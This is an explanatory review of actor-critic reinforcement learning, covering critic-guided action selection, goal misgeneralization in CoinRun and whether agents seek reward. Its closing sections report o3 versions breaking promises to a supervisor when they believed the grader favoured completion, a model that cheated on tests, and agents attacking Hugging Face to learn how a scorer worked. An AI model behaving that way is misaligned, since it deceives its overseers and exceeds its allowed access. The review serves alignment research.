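No study appears to have trained the same language model with and without a critic and then compared how well probes predict expected reward. The closest comparison is between two trained models in Xu and colleagues' study. One has PPO in its name, which suggests it was trained with a critic, but Xu and colleagues say only that the training pipelines differed. The two models shared about 38% of their value neurons, slightly less than each shared with the pretrained model. The comparison shows no sign that either training method created a new set of value neurons.

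A model can encode information about its expected reward without being trained with a critic. Probes could predict question difficulty from the activations of pretrained models and of models throughout training with GRPO, which doesn't use a critic. POISE also trains its actor without a critic network, and fitting its linear probe doesn't change the actor's weights. A critic might still add something, but if its estimates are close to the average reward for each question, as Chen and colleagues found, an actor that learned them would gain little information beyond what it already had from pretraining.

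To detect inheritance, researchers would need a reward that doesn't depend only on difficulty. They could add a bonus of 0.5 to the reward for every response to a chemistry question, right or wrong, but not for physics questions. As with the lamp bonus in the robot experiment suggested earlier, the critic would have to learn this bonus but the actor would have no use for it. In a second run, the researchers would give the bonus to physics instead. If a probe for expected reward, fitted only to other subjects, gave higher estimates for whichever subject had the bonus, the actor would have learned something about reward that pretraining couldn't have taught it. Repeating both runs with GRPO, which has no critic, would show whether this depended on having one.

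## How much of what the critic knows fails to reach the actor?

In several robot-control tasks, agents do far better when a program consults the critic before each action than when the actor chooses alone. This suggests that much of the critic's information doesn't affect the actor's choices, because consulting the critic should add little if it did. But consulting the critic also makes the agent's actions less random and gives it more computation, so the improvement can be larger than the missing information alone would explain.

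The test measures only how the actor ranks actions. An actor that always took the action its critic rated highest would gain nothing from having the critic check its choices, even if, like the ideal assembly-line actor, it contained no estimate of return.

Conversely, a critic can improve the choices of an actor that already ranks actions correctly, just by removing some of the randomness. At the charging dock, the actor correctly favours driving forward and does so 80% of the time. If a program samples two actions from it and takes the one with the higher $Q$, the robot turns away only when both samples turn away, so it drives forward 96% of the time.

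### Turning a value function into a policy

Much of the evidence comes from *offline* reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, trained critics on such data, froze them, and derived policies from each critic in three ways:

- Weighted imitation copies the recorded actions, giving each a weight of $\exp(\alpha A)$, where $A$ is its estimated advantage.
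- Slope-following uses DDPG's update, plus a term that keeps the actor close to the recorded actions.
- Selection trains a policy purely to imitate the data, samples up to 64 actions from it and takes the one with the highest $Q$.

The table shows average scores for five tasks. Scores are comparable only within a row. All three policies in a row used the same type of critic.

| Task | Weighted imitation | Slope-following | Selection |
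|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged running | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Cheetah-like running | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Kitchen tasks with a robot arm | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Four-legged robot in a large maze | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Rearranging objects, from images | 23 | 20 | 14 |

In 15 of 16 combinations of task and critic, slope-following did about as well as weighted imitation or better. Park and colleagues found that the choice between these two methods often mattered more than the choice of method for training the critic.

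Weighted imitation loses information because it can only blend actions that are in the data. If the recorded steering angles in some state are 0.1 and 0.3 and the critic's $Q$ peaks at 0.5, the actor's average action can't exceed 0.3, but an actor that follows the slope of $Q$ can go higher. Large weights also waste data. With $\alpha = 3$, an action with an advantage of +1 counts about 400 times as much as one with an advantage of −1, so a few examples can dominate training.

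An actor's weights can still encode much of the critic's ranking. On the two-legged running task, the slope-following actor scored much higher than direct selection by the critic.

### Consulting the critic at decision time

Park and colleagues also tried correcting a finished actor. Before each action, their program moves the actor's choice a little way up the critic's slope:

$$a \leftarrow a + \beta\, \nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

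On the narrow bridge from the steering example, the slope of $Q$ is 10 when the actor outputs 0. With $\beta = 0.03$, the correction moves the action to 0.3 and raises $Q$ from −2.5 to −0.4. Park and colleagues tested the correction on eight tasks, including mazes, kitchen tasks and running, and report improvements on many of them, often large ones.

These actors had learned by weighted imitation, so the correction supplied a slope they had never received in training. Park and colleagues also attribute the gain mainly to states unlike the training data. When similar agents continued learning online, their errors often stayed flat on recorded states but fell on the states they visited themselves. The result is therefore weaker evidence about familiar states than about unfamiliar ones, where the actor and critic may disagree for other reasons.

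A more direct test samples $N$ actions from an actor already trained with a critic, then has the critic pick the one it rates highest. In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Puzzle-4x4, a simulated robot task that requires logical reasoning, and compared the actor with one that had only imitated the data. The table shows both actors' success rates with this selection.

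| Actor | $N=1$ | $N=2$ | $N=4$ | $N=8$ | $N=16$ | $N=32$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic-trained | 32.0% | 63.6% | 71.6% | 64.9% | 68.9% | 66.2% |
| Imitation only | 0.0% | 32.0% | 64.4% | 75.6% | 78.2% | 76.4% |

Letting the critic choose between two samples doubled the critic-trained actor's success rate. With enough samples, the actor that had learned nothing from the critic did even better. Sampling alone doesn't explain such gains. On a separate cube-moving task, the imitation policy succeeded 7.2% of the time by itself, 6.7% when one of 32 samples was chosen at random, and 77.1% when the critic chose from four.

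Still, the doubling could occur even if the critic-trained actor had learned which actions were better. Suppose a task requires 20 correct choices in a row and an actor makes each one correctly 94.5% of the time. It succeeds in 32% of attempts. If a perfect critic picks the better of two samples at each step, the success rate rises to 94%, although the actor already strongly preferred the right actions. A comparison with the actor's most probable action would help to separate what the actor failed to learn from the randomness of its sampling.

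More samples eventually stop helping. On the cube task, success fell from 77.1% with four samples to 62.4% with 32. Lin and colleagues suggest that a larger set is more likely to include an unusual action that the critic overrates.

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, instead steer an imitation policy with the critic's slope. The policy turns random noise into an action over several steps, and their method, QGF, adds a multiple of the slope at each step. On 20 robot-arm tasks, QGF did slightly better than the best of five methods that train the actor against the same critic. Training can therefore transfer about as much of the critic's ranking as this kind of steering can, though most of the five methods transferred less.

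In a comparison closer to this question, they steered an imitation policy with the type of critic that QAM, one of those methods, learns with its own actor. The steered policy outperformed the QAM actor, which therefore had not made full use of what such a critic can provide.

Some recent methods are designed from the start to select actions with the critic. When learning from recorded data, *Value Flows* (2025) samples actions from an imitation policy and picks the one with the highest $Q$. It trains a separate actor only for later online learning.

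### Local peaks of Q

An actor that follows the slope perfectly can still miss the best action. Suppose a car approaches a rock. Steering left leads to a long road and steering right to a short one, and the critic's estimate is the higher of two parabolas:

$$Q(a) = \max\left(5 - 40(a+0.5)^2,\ 10 - 40(a-0.5)^2\right)$$

| Steering | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Q$ | 5 | 1.4 | 0 | 10 |
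| Slope | 0 | −24 | +40 | 0 |

The valley between the peaks is at about −0.06. The critic's slope is negative at −0.2, so small updates move an actor that starts there left until it reaches −0.5, where the slope is zero. Deleting the right-hand peak from the critic would not change any of these updates. The critic outputs 10 for steering at 0.5, but the deterministic policy gradient only evaluates the slope at the actor's own action. Updates for other states might push the action across the valley by accident, because all states share the actor's weights, but this state's own updates would not.

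In *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions*, Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024) trained agents with TD3, a DDPG variant with two critics, on modified locomotion tasks in which only certain patches of the action space work. In the hopping task, for example, any action outside these patches applies no force to the joints. Plots of the critic's output showed several separate peaks in some of the restricted tasks, and in one task the actor had settled on a lower peak.

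Their remedy is to train extra actors on altered copies of $Q$. After the first actor finds the peak worth 5, the program replaces every lower value with 5. This flattens the left-hand peak and leaves only the one that rises to 10. A flat surface has no slope to follow, so they train a smoother approximation of the altered $Q$. The agent then takes whichever actor's proposed action has the highest $Q$.

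This method outperformed a single actor overall on seven tasks, including restricted locomotion and recommending items from a catalogue of 10,000. In a more direct test, Jain and colleagues trained an agent with three actors until it performed optimally. When they removed the extra actors, performance fell significantly even though the critic was unchanged. Soft actor-critic can get stuck too, because its whole distribution of actions may settle around one peak.

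Local peaks can also cause a behavioural test to miss the gap. If the program samples only actions close to −0.5, none will score above 5, and the actor will appear to have learned everything it could from the critic. *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* (2025) avoids the problem by removing the actor and designing the critic so that a program can find the highest-scoring action directly.

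### Small actors and deliberate limits

The actor might be too small to reproduce the critic's ranking in every state. Jain and colleagues argue against this because the same single actors performed well on the unrestricted versions of the locomotion tasks. Their argument is incomplete, since the best action in a restricted task may jump between patches as the state changes, which could require a larger network. But actor size had a mixed effect in earlier experiments, and Zhou and colleagues found that enlarging both networks from 0.8 million to 3.2 million parameters did not improve QAM's performance, while QGF's rose almost fourfold on the same tasks. At 12.7 million parameters both methods got worse, and the QAM agent couldn't complete the tasks at all. An actor that fails to improve with four times the parameters is probably limited by its training rather than its size.

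Designers also deliberately restrict offline actors, because a critic can be badly wrong about actions that are missing from the data. Suppose the recorded driver always steers at 0 on the wide road, where $Q = 100 - (a-0.5)^2$, and training subtracts a penalty of $a^2$. The best action under this penalty is 0.25, where the critic's slope is still 0.5. Steering further right would therefore raise $Q$, even though the actor has learned exactly what its designers asked for. In Park and colleagues' experiments on a maze task, the strength of this restriction determined whether slope-following benefited more from extra data for the critic or for the actor.

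This explanation doesn't cover the restricted locomotion tasks, where the agents learned online without any penalty for leaving a dataset. It could account for part of the gain when a program corrects an offline actor.

### When more computation is enough

Using the critic to evaluate positions several steps ahead can help even an actor that maximizes its critic exactly. Suppose five positions in a corridor have estimated values of 3, 5, 4, 4 and 7, and the goal is at the far end. An agent that moves to the best neighbouring position, or stays where it is, will get stuck at 5. An agent that looks three steps ahead will find the 7 and pass through the lower values to reach it. The actor in this example already follows the critic's estimates exactly, including the misleading peak at 5.

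Bagatella and Martius (2023), in *Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration*, compared actors with planners that used the same learned values. The planners simulated sequences of actions with a learned model of the environment and used the values to score the final states. They usually beat the actors across four environments, including a maze and one where a robot pushes objects. Bagatella and Martius attribute much of the difference to false local maxima in the learned values, which a planner can escape if it looks far enough ahead. The environment model also gives the planners some information about the consequences of actions that isn't in the critic's estimates.

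An actor can benefit from extra computation without help from a critic. The Sokoban agents, for example, solved more levels when they had to wait before moving.

### Text generation guided by a PPO critic

Developers usually discard the critic when they release a language model trained with PPO. In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) kept it and used it to search for better text. Before choosing each token, their program explores a tree of possible continuations. The language model proposes tokens, the critic scores the partial texts, and the search returns more often to branches with high scores. After up to 50 rounds, the program chooses a token according to how often the search visited it.

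| Task | Model alone | Critic picks one finished text | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive continuation of a negative prompt | 52.4% | 51.5% | 86.7% |
| Negative continuation of a positive prompt | 65.3% | 65.6% | 91.1% |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.188 | 0.178 | 0.124 |
| Question-answering accuracy | 58.7% | – | 59.1% |
| Reward for chat responses | 1.72 | – | 1.75 |

Search made a large difference on the sentiment and toxicity tasks, but hardly any on question answering or chat. Training the sentiment models for four times as many steps didn't match the gain from search.

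The middle column suggests that the critic's knowledge alone does not explain the gains from search. For sentiment, the critic chose among 50 finished texts. If each text had a 52% chance of being positive, the set would almost certainly contain a positive one, and a critic that could recognize it would succeed nearly every time. Yet its choices were no better than single samples. Using the critic to choose each token without a search also reduced the chat reward from 1.72 to 0.89. The critic's individual estimates therefore seem to have been unreliable, and the search may have helped by combining many of them. The search also uses the actual reward whenever it reaches the end of a text, which is information that neither network has.

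Liu and colleagues found that replacing the critic with the reward model, which scores complete texts, lowered the success rate on the sentiment task and reduced the chat reward to 1.70.

The newer experiment by Xu and colleagues replaced the separate critic with a probe on the language model's activations. The probe chose between candidate paragraphs better than the model's own ratings did, so the activations held information about success that the ratings didn't fully reflect. An actor could similarly encode which action is better and still fail to choose it.

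The robot experiments above didn't test for this, because they compared only the agents' behavior. In the two-peaked example, researchers could vary the height of the right-hand peak between states and probe an actor stuck on the left-hand peak for that height. If the probe worked on this actor but not on an untrained network, the actor would contain information about the better option without acting on it. If the probe failed on the trained actor, the information probably never reached it.

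## Do the actor and critic misgeneralize to the same goal?

Researchers have directly compared how an actor and its critic misgeneralize in only one game, CoinRun, and the two failed in different ways. The critic's estimate was highest where the reward had been during training, but the actor ran past that spot. A critic's estimates can therefore be a poor predictor of what the agent will do. The result is weaker evidence that the two networks learned different goals, because the test put both in a situation that never occurred in training.

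### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a platform game. The agent starts at the left of each level, and its only reward is 10 for reaching a coin, which ends the level. They trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

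The reward in CoinRun was correct. The agent misgeneralized because no training level required different behaviour for "get the coin" and "go right". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this example to distinguish goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, in which developers give a model an imperfect proxy for what they want.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test of whether an agent's path is better explained by the agent heading for some goal or by it following a fixed rule from observations to actions. If the goal explanation fits better but the agent earns little reward, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization. In a test on artificial paths in a 20 × 20 grid, a path to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, compared with 0.07 for a mostly random path. The calculation is impractical for complex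 games, so in CoinRun they inferred the goal informally from the agent's behaviour. The definition concerns only behaviour, so an agent can meet it without representing a goal or return.

They then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Randomizing the coin's position in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further. There were 100,000 levels, so even 2% gave the agents 2,000 to learn from.

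The original agent may not have ignored the coin completely, because it missed the coin less often than Langosco and colleagues calculated for an agent that couldn't see it. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar gap in a repeat of the experiment. The agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a simple program that always moved right, with or without a jump. Armstrong and colleagues think their agent did better only because it was more skilled at avoiding obstacles, and they saw it jump against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin just behind it. Skill explains the original gap less convincingly, because the baseline there measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin, so the original agent may have been weakly attracted to the coin.

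Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in three other tasks:

- An agent trained to find cheese in the corner of a maze failed in the same way as the maze-solving network discussed earlier. Varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner helped, but the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.
- An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time.
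- An agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half of them were useless.

### What the critic valued

To find out what the critic had learned in CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues compared its output for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped which pixels affected the estimate most and found that the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, though they caution that the maps alone can't rule out some effect of the coin. Hilton and colleagues' CoinRun critic, for example, reacted to a background shape that looked like a coin next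 to a wall.

Langosco and colleagues then changed the end wall so that the agent could pass through it. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would normally be, and lower on the other side. The agent still went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. An agent with a 3% chance of stopping each time would have only about a 3% chance of going through all 114 times.

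*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* concludes that the critic learned the proxy goal "move to the wall" and the actor learned "move right". It attributes the difference to *inductive biases*, the tendencies that make a network learn some patterns more readily than others.

### Did they learn different goals?

The actor and critic shared a convolutional network that processed the image, and each had its own output layers on top of it. The actor therefore had access to the visual features from which the critic calculated its estimate, including whatever indicated the end wall. A probe on the shared layers would probably have decoded the critic's estimate even while the agent was running past the point where that estimate was highest.

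Different inductive biases are one explanation, but the difference in what the actor and critic have to output may be enough. The critic has to output a number that changes as the agent gets closer to the reward, so it needs to detect something that marks the end of the level, which the wall does. The actor only has to move right and get past obstacles, which it can do without detecting the end wall, just as the assembly-line actor can ignore the number of parts left.

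PPO also never trains an actor to seek states with a high $V$, because it uses $V$ mainly as a baseline. In training, moving right near the end of a level always led to the coin, where the level ended, so neither the actor nor the critic was trained on the space beyond the wall. The critic's lower estimate there and the actor's continued movement right are both extrapolations.

Langosco and colleagues say that an actor consistent with the critic should stay at the wall, or return to it after passing through. But stopping where the value is highest would be a bad strategy even with a perfect critic. The robot that receives rewards of 0, 0 and 10 passes through states worth 8.1, 9 and 10, and it has to act in the last state to collect the 10. If it stayed there, it would earn nothing. Passing through the wall is therefore not clearly inconsistent with the critic's estimates. The agent's failure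 to turn back after the estimate had fallen is better evidence that the actor and critic differ.

The agent was no longer learning during the test, but if training had continued with the new wall, the critic could have influenced that choice. Suppose the critic's estimates were 9 at the wall and 6 beyond it. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, the one-step advantage estimate for passing through would be $0.999 \times 6 - 9 \approx -3$, so PPO would make this action less likely.

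The actor could also have learned to run right without a critic. If the critic had always output zero, an action 20 steps before the coin would still have had an estimated advantage of $10 \times (0.999 \times 0.95)^{20} \approx 3.5$, with a discount of 0.999 and a $\lambda$ of 0.95. The levels were ambiguous, so each network could have learned its own proxy from them.

Some evidence suggests that a critic can make an actor generalize worse. *WCM* (2026), a paper on training robot controllers, describes a PPO-style agent whose performance in unfamiliar conditions first improved and then declined. When the critic's estimate was fixed at zero, the agent did better in unfamiliar conditions at a similar level of performance in familiar ones, which suggests that the critic's overfitting may have affected the actor. But the measure was task performance, so the agent may have become clumsier rather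 than started pursuing the wrong goal.

In other games, such as one where the agent uses keys to open chests, the actor and critic might fail in the same way. When chests are plentiful, each extra key lets the agent open one more chest, so an accurate critic's estimate would rise with every key. If the estimate still rose with every key when keys were plentiful, it would match the actor's tendency to collect them all. Langosco and colleagues compared the actor and critic only in CoinRun, so we don't know whether this happened.

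A more general comparison would be to try each available action in a simulator, record the reward and the critic's estimate for the next state, and check how often the actor chose the best action by that measure. If the actor agreed with the critic in familiar levels but not in new ones, that would be much better evidence that they generalize differently.

### Reading an agent's goal from its critic

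The table shows the four possible combinations when someone moves the coin.

| | Critic's estimate rises near the coin | Critic's estimate rises near the end wall |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor goes to the coin** | The agent succeeds, and its critic correctly indicates its goal. | The agent succeeds, but its critic wrongly suggests a problem. |
| **Actor runs to the right** | The agent fails, but its critic wrongly suggests that all is well. | The agent fails. Its critic reveals a problem but may not show what the agent will do. |

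CoinRun is an example of the bottom-right combination. The bottom-left combination would most mislead someone who checked only the critic. Langosco and colleagues note that it could occur because an actor can fail to match even a critic that has learned the true value function. Jain and colleagues saw a related mismatch during training, when an actor settled on a local maximum of $Q$ although the critic gave other actions higher values.

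Even an accurate critic might not assign a high value near the coin, because $V$ depends on the current policy. If an agent runs past a moved coin 80% of the time, the correct value just before the coin is about 2 rather than the full reward of 10. That low estimate wouldn't show whether the agent was trying to reach the coin and failing, or heading somewhere else.

Critics can also become less accurate in new conditions, where people would most like to use them. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) tested critics for language models on problems that increasingly differed from the critics' training data. On familiar problems, a standard critic did only modestly worse than a generative critic, which writes its assessment as text. The standard critic's squared error was more than twice the generative critic's on harder competition problems.

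The essay *Human preferences as RL critic values* proposes reading and editing an agent's values through its critic. It suggests that human preferences may largely come from a critic-like system in the brain, and that an AI system with a similar critic would be easier to align. A developer could prompt the system to think about human flourishing, for example, and then strengthen the connections from the active concepts to the critic's output. The essay acknowledges that developers would still have to decide which values they wanted, find the right concepts inside the network and deal with the risk that both could change later.

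A reader objected that heroin would strongly excite a person's reward system, yet people who have never taken it don't generally prefer it. The reader argued that the actor stores this aversion, which people learn over their lives, so someone who examined only the critic would get their values wrong. The essay's author replied that the critic is involved in the decision to avoid heroin, because when a person imagines withdrawal and a ruined life, the critic rates those outcomes very badly. The author accepts that the actor controls much of our behaviour, but maintains that the critic still controls that behaviour through having trained the actor, "minus generalization errors".

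This answer is more promising for agents that predict the outcomes of their actions and have a critic evaluate them before acting, like those in the previous section, than for agents that discard the critic after training. An ordinary PPO actor doesn't have a critic evaluate predicted outcomes before it acts, and in CoinRun the problem consisted entirely of generalization errors.

Editing a PPO agent's critic would not affect the actor unless training continued. If it did, the effect could still be small, because PPO gives the next state's value little weight at the usual $\lambda$ of 0.95. Training would also gradually undo the edit, because the critic's targets come from rewards that haven't changed. In DDPG, an edit would affect the actor's training only if it changed the slope of $Q$ with respect to the action, not just its level.

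### Which goal does training select?

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare exceptions may not be enough to correct an agent. They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent that pursues the proxy goal can lose a lot of reward there. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that earns nothing in these levels but performs perfectly in the others has an average return at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum could therefore produce this agent. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that when the two goals lead to exactly the same optimal behaviour in training, training can produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong one. Neither result shows how likely these outcomes are.

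In grid-world experiments, ordinary PPO training needed about 10% distinguishing levels in a maze where the cheese was usually in a corner and in a version of the keys-and-chests task, but 1% was enough in a maze where the cheese was usually on a dish. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule. The type of variation may also matter. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which separately replicated the CoinRun failure, found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level during training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

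Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training more often on levels with high *regret*, which is the best possible return minus the agent's own. An agent that always goes to the corner has almost no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it isn't. Searching for high-regret levels will therefore find the distinguishing ones without anyone having to identify the proxy goal. They prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum can't misgeneralize badly on any possible level. In the corner maze, all their regret-based methods worked when only 1% of the original levels were distinguishing.

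The remedy depends on a good estimate of the best possible return. In the keys-and-chests task, the more flexible method did worse than ordinary training when its estimate was the highest return the agent had achieved on a level. With the exact maximum, it worked at every nonzero proportion of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%. If there are no distinguishing levels, as in the original CoinRun training, the program can find them only if it can create them.

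Armstrong and colleagues used images from 50 new levels with moved coins, but no reward information from those levels. Their algorithm, ACE, compared the images to the situations that had earned rewards in training. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person picked the correct one, and the agent trained on it for another 100,000 steps. It then got the coin in 71.7% of levels, up from 59.1%. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates, with no human choice, got it in 65.4%. ACE is proprietary, which makes the result hard for others to build on.

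The order of training also affects which objects agents prefer. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 PPO agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes. Most agents trained on one object and then on another. Each agent then chose between objects in 276 pairs, which included shapes and colours it had never encountered. Preferences from the first stage often persisted after the second, even for features that the second object lacked. When the two training objects shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and learned less about the second object's new feature. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent had followed colour, so neither preference can be assumed for a new task.

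The agents' preferences were also consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score based on some of the agent's choices. For 89.7% of the remaining pairs of objects, the scores correctly predicted which one the agent would choose more often. An agent could behave this way because it estimates the return from each object and compares the estimates, or because its network simply responds more strongly to some shapes and colours than to others, as the Sokoban network responds more strongly to some routes.

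### Is reward itself the goal?

More varied levels can rule out "go right" or "go to the corner" as successful goals, but not "do whatever earns reward", because an agent with that goal would do well in any training level. Researchers disagree about how likely trained agents are to adopt this goal.

*Reward is not the optimization target* defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without getting reward. The essay argues that training is unlikely to produce such agents by default. Selecting agents for high reward selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies the reward. For example, if the goal is the only red object in every level, agents that seek red objects do as well as agents that seek reward. The essay also compares training to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but didn't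 produce people who care mainly about it.

CoinRun fits this argument, because the agent learned a behavior that had always coincided with reward. But it isn't a strong test, because the agent didn't receive its reward as an input and never had to choose between the reward and the task. We therefore can't tell what an agent that knew about its reward would have done.

A later note limits the essay to policy-gradient methods such as PPO that don't use a model of the environment. People who disagree with the essay reply that even these methods can produce a policy with an inner algorithm that pursues reward. In the earlier example with two levers, suppose someone swaps the levers after training. A network with no memory that has learned to pull the left lever will keep pulling it and get no reward. A recurrent network that receives its past rewards as input, and has trained with occasional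 swaps, can switch levers after a few failures without any change to its weights.

This agent would presumably also follow a false reward signal to the wrong lever, which comes close to the essay's definition of a reward optimizer. It still wouldn't need an estimate of return, because a rule such as "switch after five pulls without a reward" could be enough. The example shows that PPO can produce reward-seeking behaviour, but the agent needs information about its reward and a training environment where using that information increases its reward.

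Language models may meet both conditions. They learn about rewards and graders in pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins, and guessing what the grader will reward can help with many different tasks. The essay acknowledges that broad training might reinforce reasoning about reward, and that it does not analyse the effect of pretraining.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this directly on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on synthetic documents that made opposite claims. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards completing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. They didn't put these claims in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve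 them or recognize a test. Each model then got a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

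How honest the late version was depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more often as training went on, while their preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, a model that had learned to cheat on tests was more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences than the original model, with an average difference of 86 points compared with 33.

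This is stronger evidence of reward-seeking than anything in the CoinRun experiments, but it doesn't suggest that the models copied a value function from a critic. The documents changed the models' behaviour without further reinforcement learning, so the models must have been applying new information about the grader. Value estimates stored during training would have reflected the old rewards. Højmark and colleagues also didn't measure how much reward the models expected. A model could follow the grader's preferences without estimating its return, either because it values approval or because approval serves some other aim. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least comparably plausible and carry different risks.

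Similarly, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research, found that OpenAI agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. This is evidence that the agents were modelling the scorer, not that they had inherited a value function.
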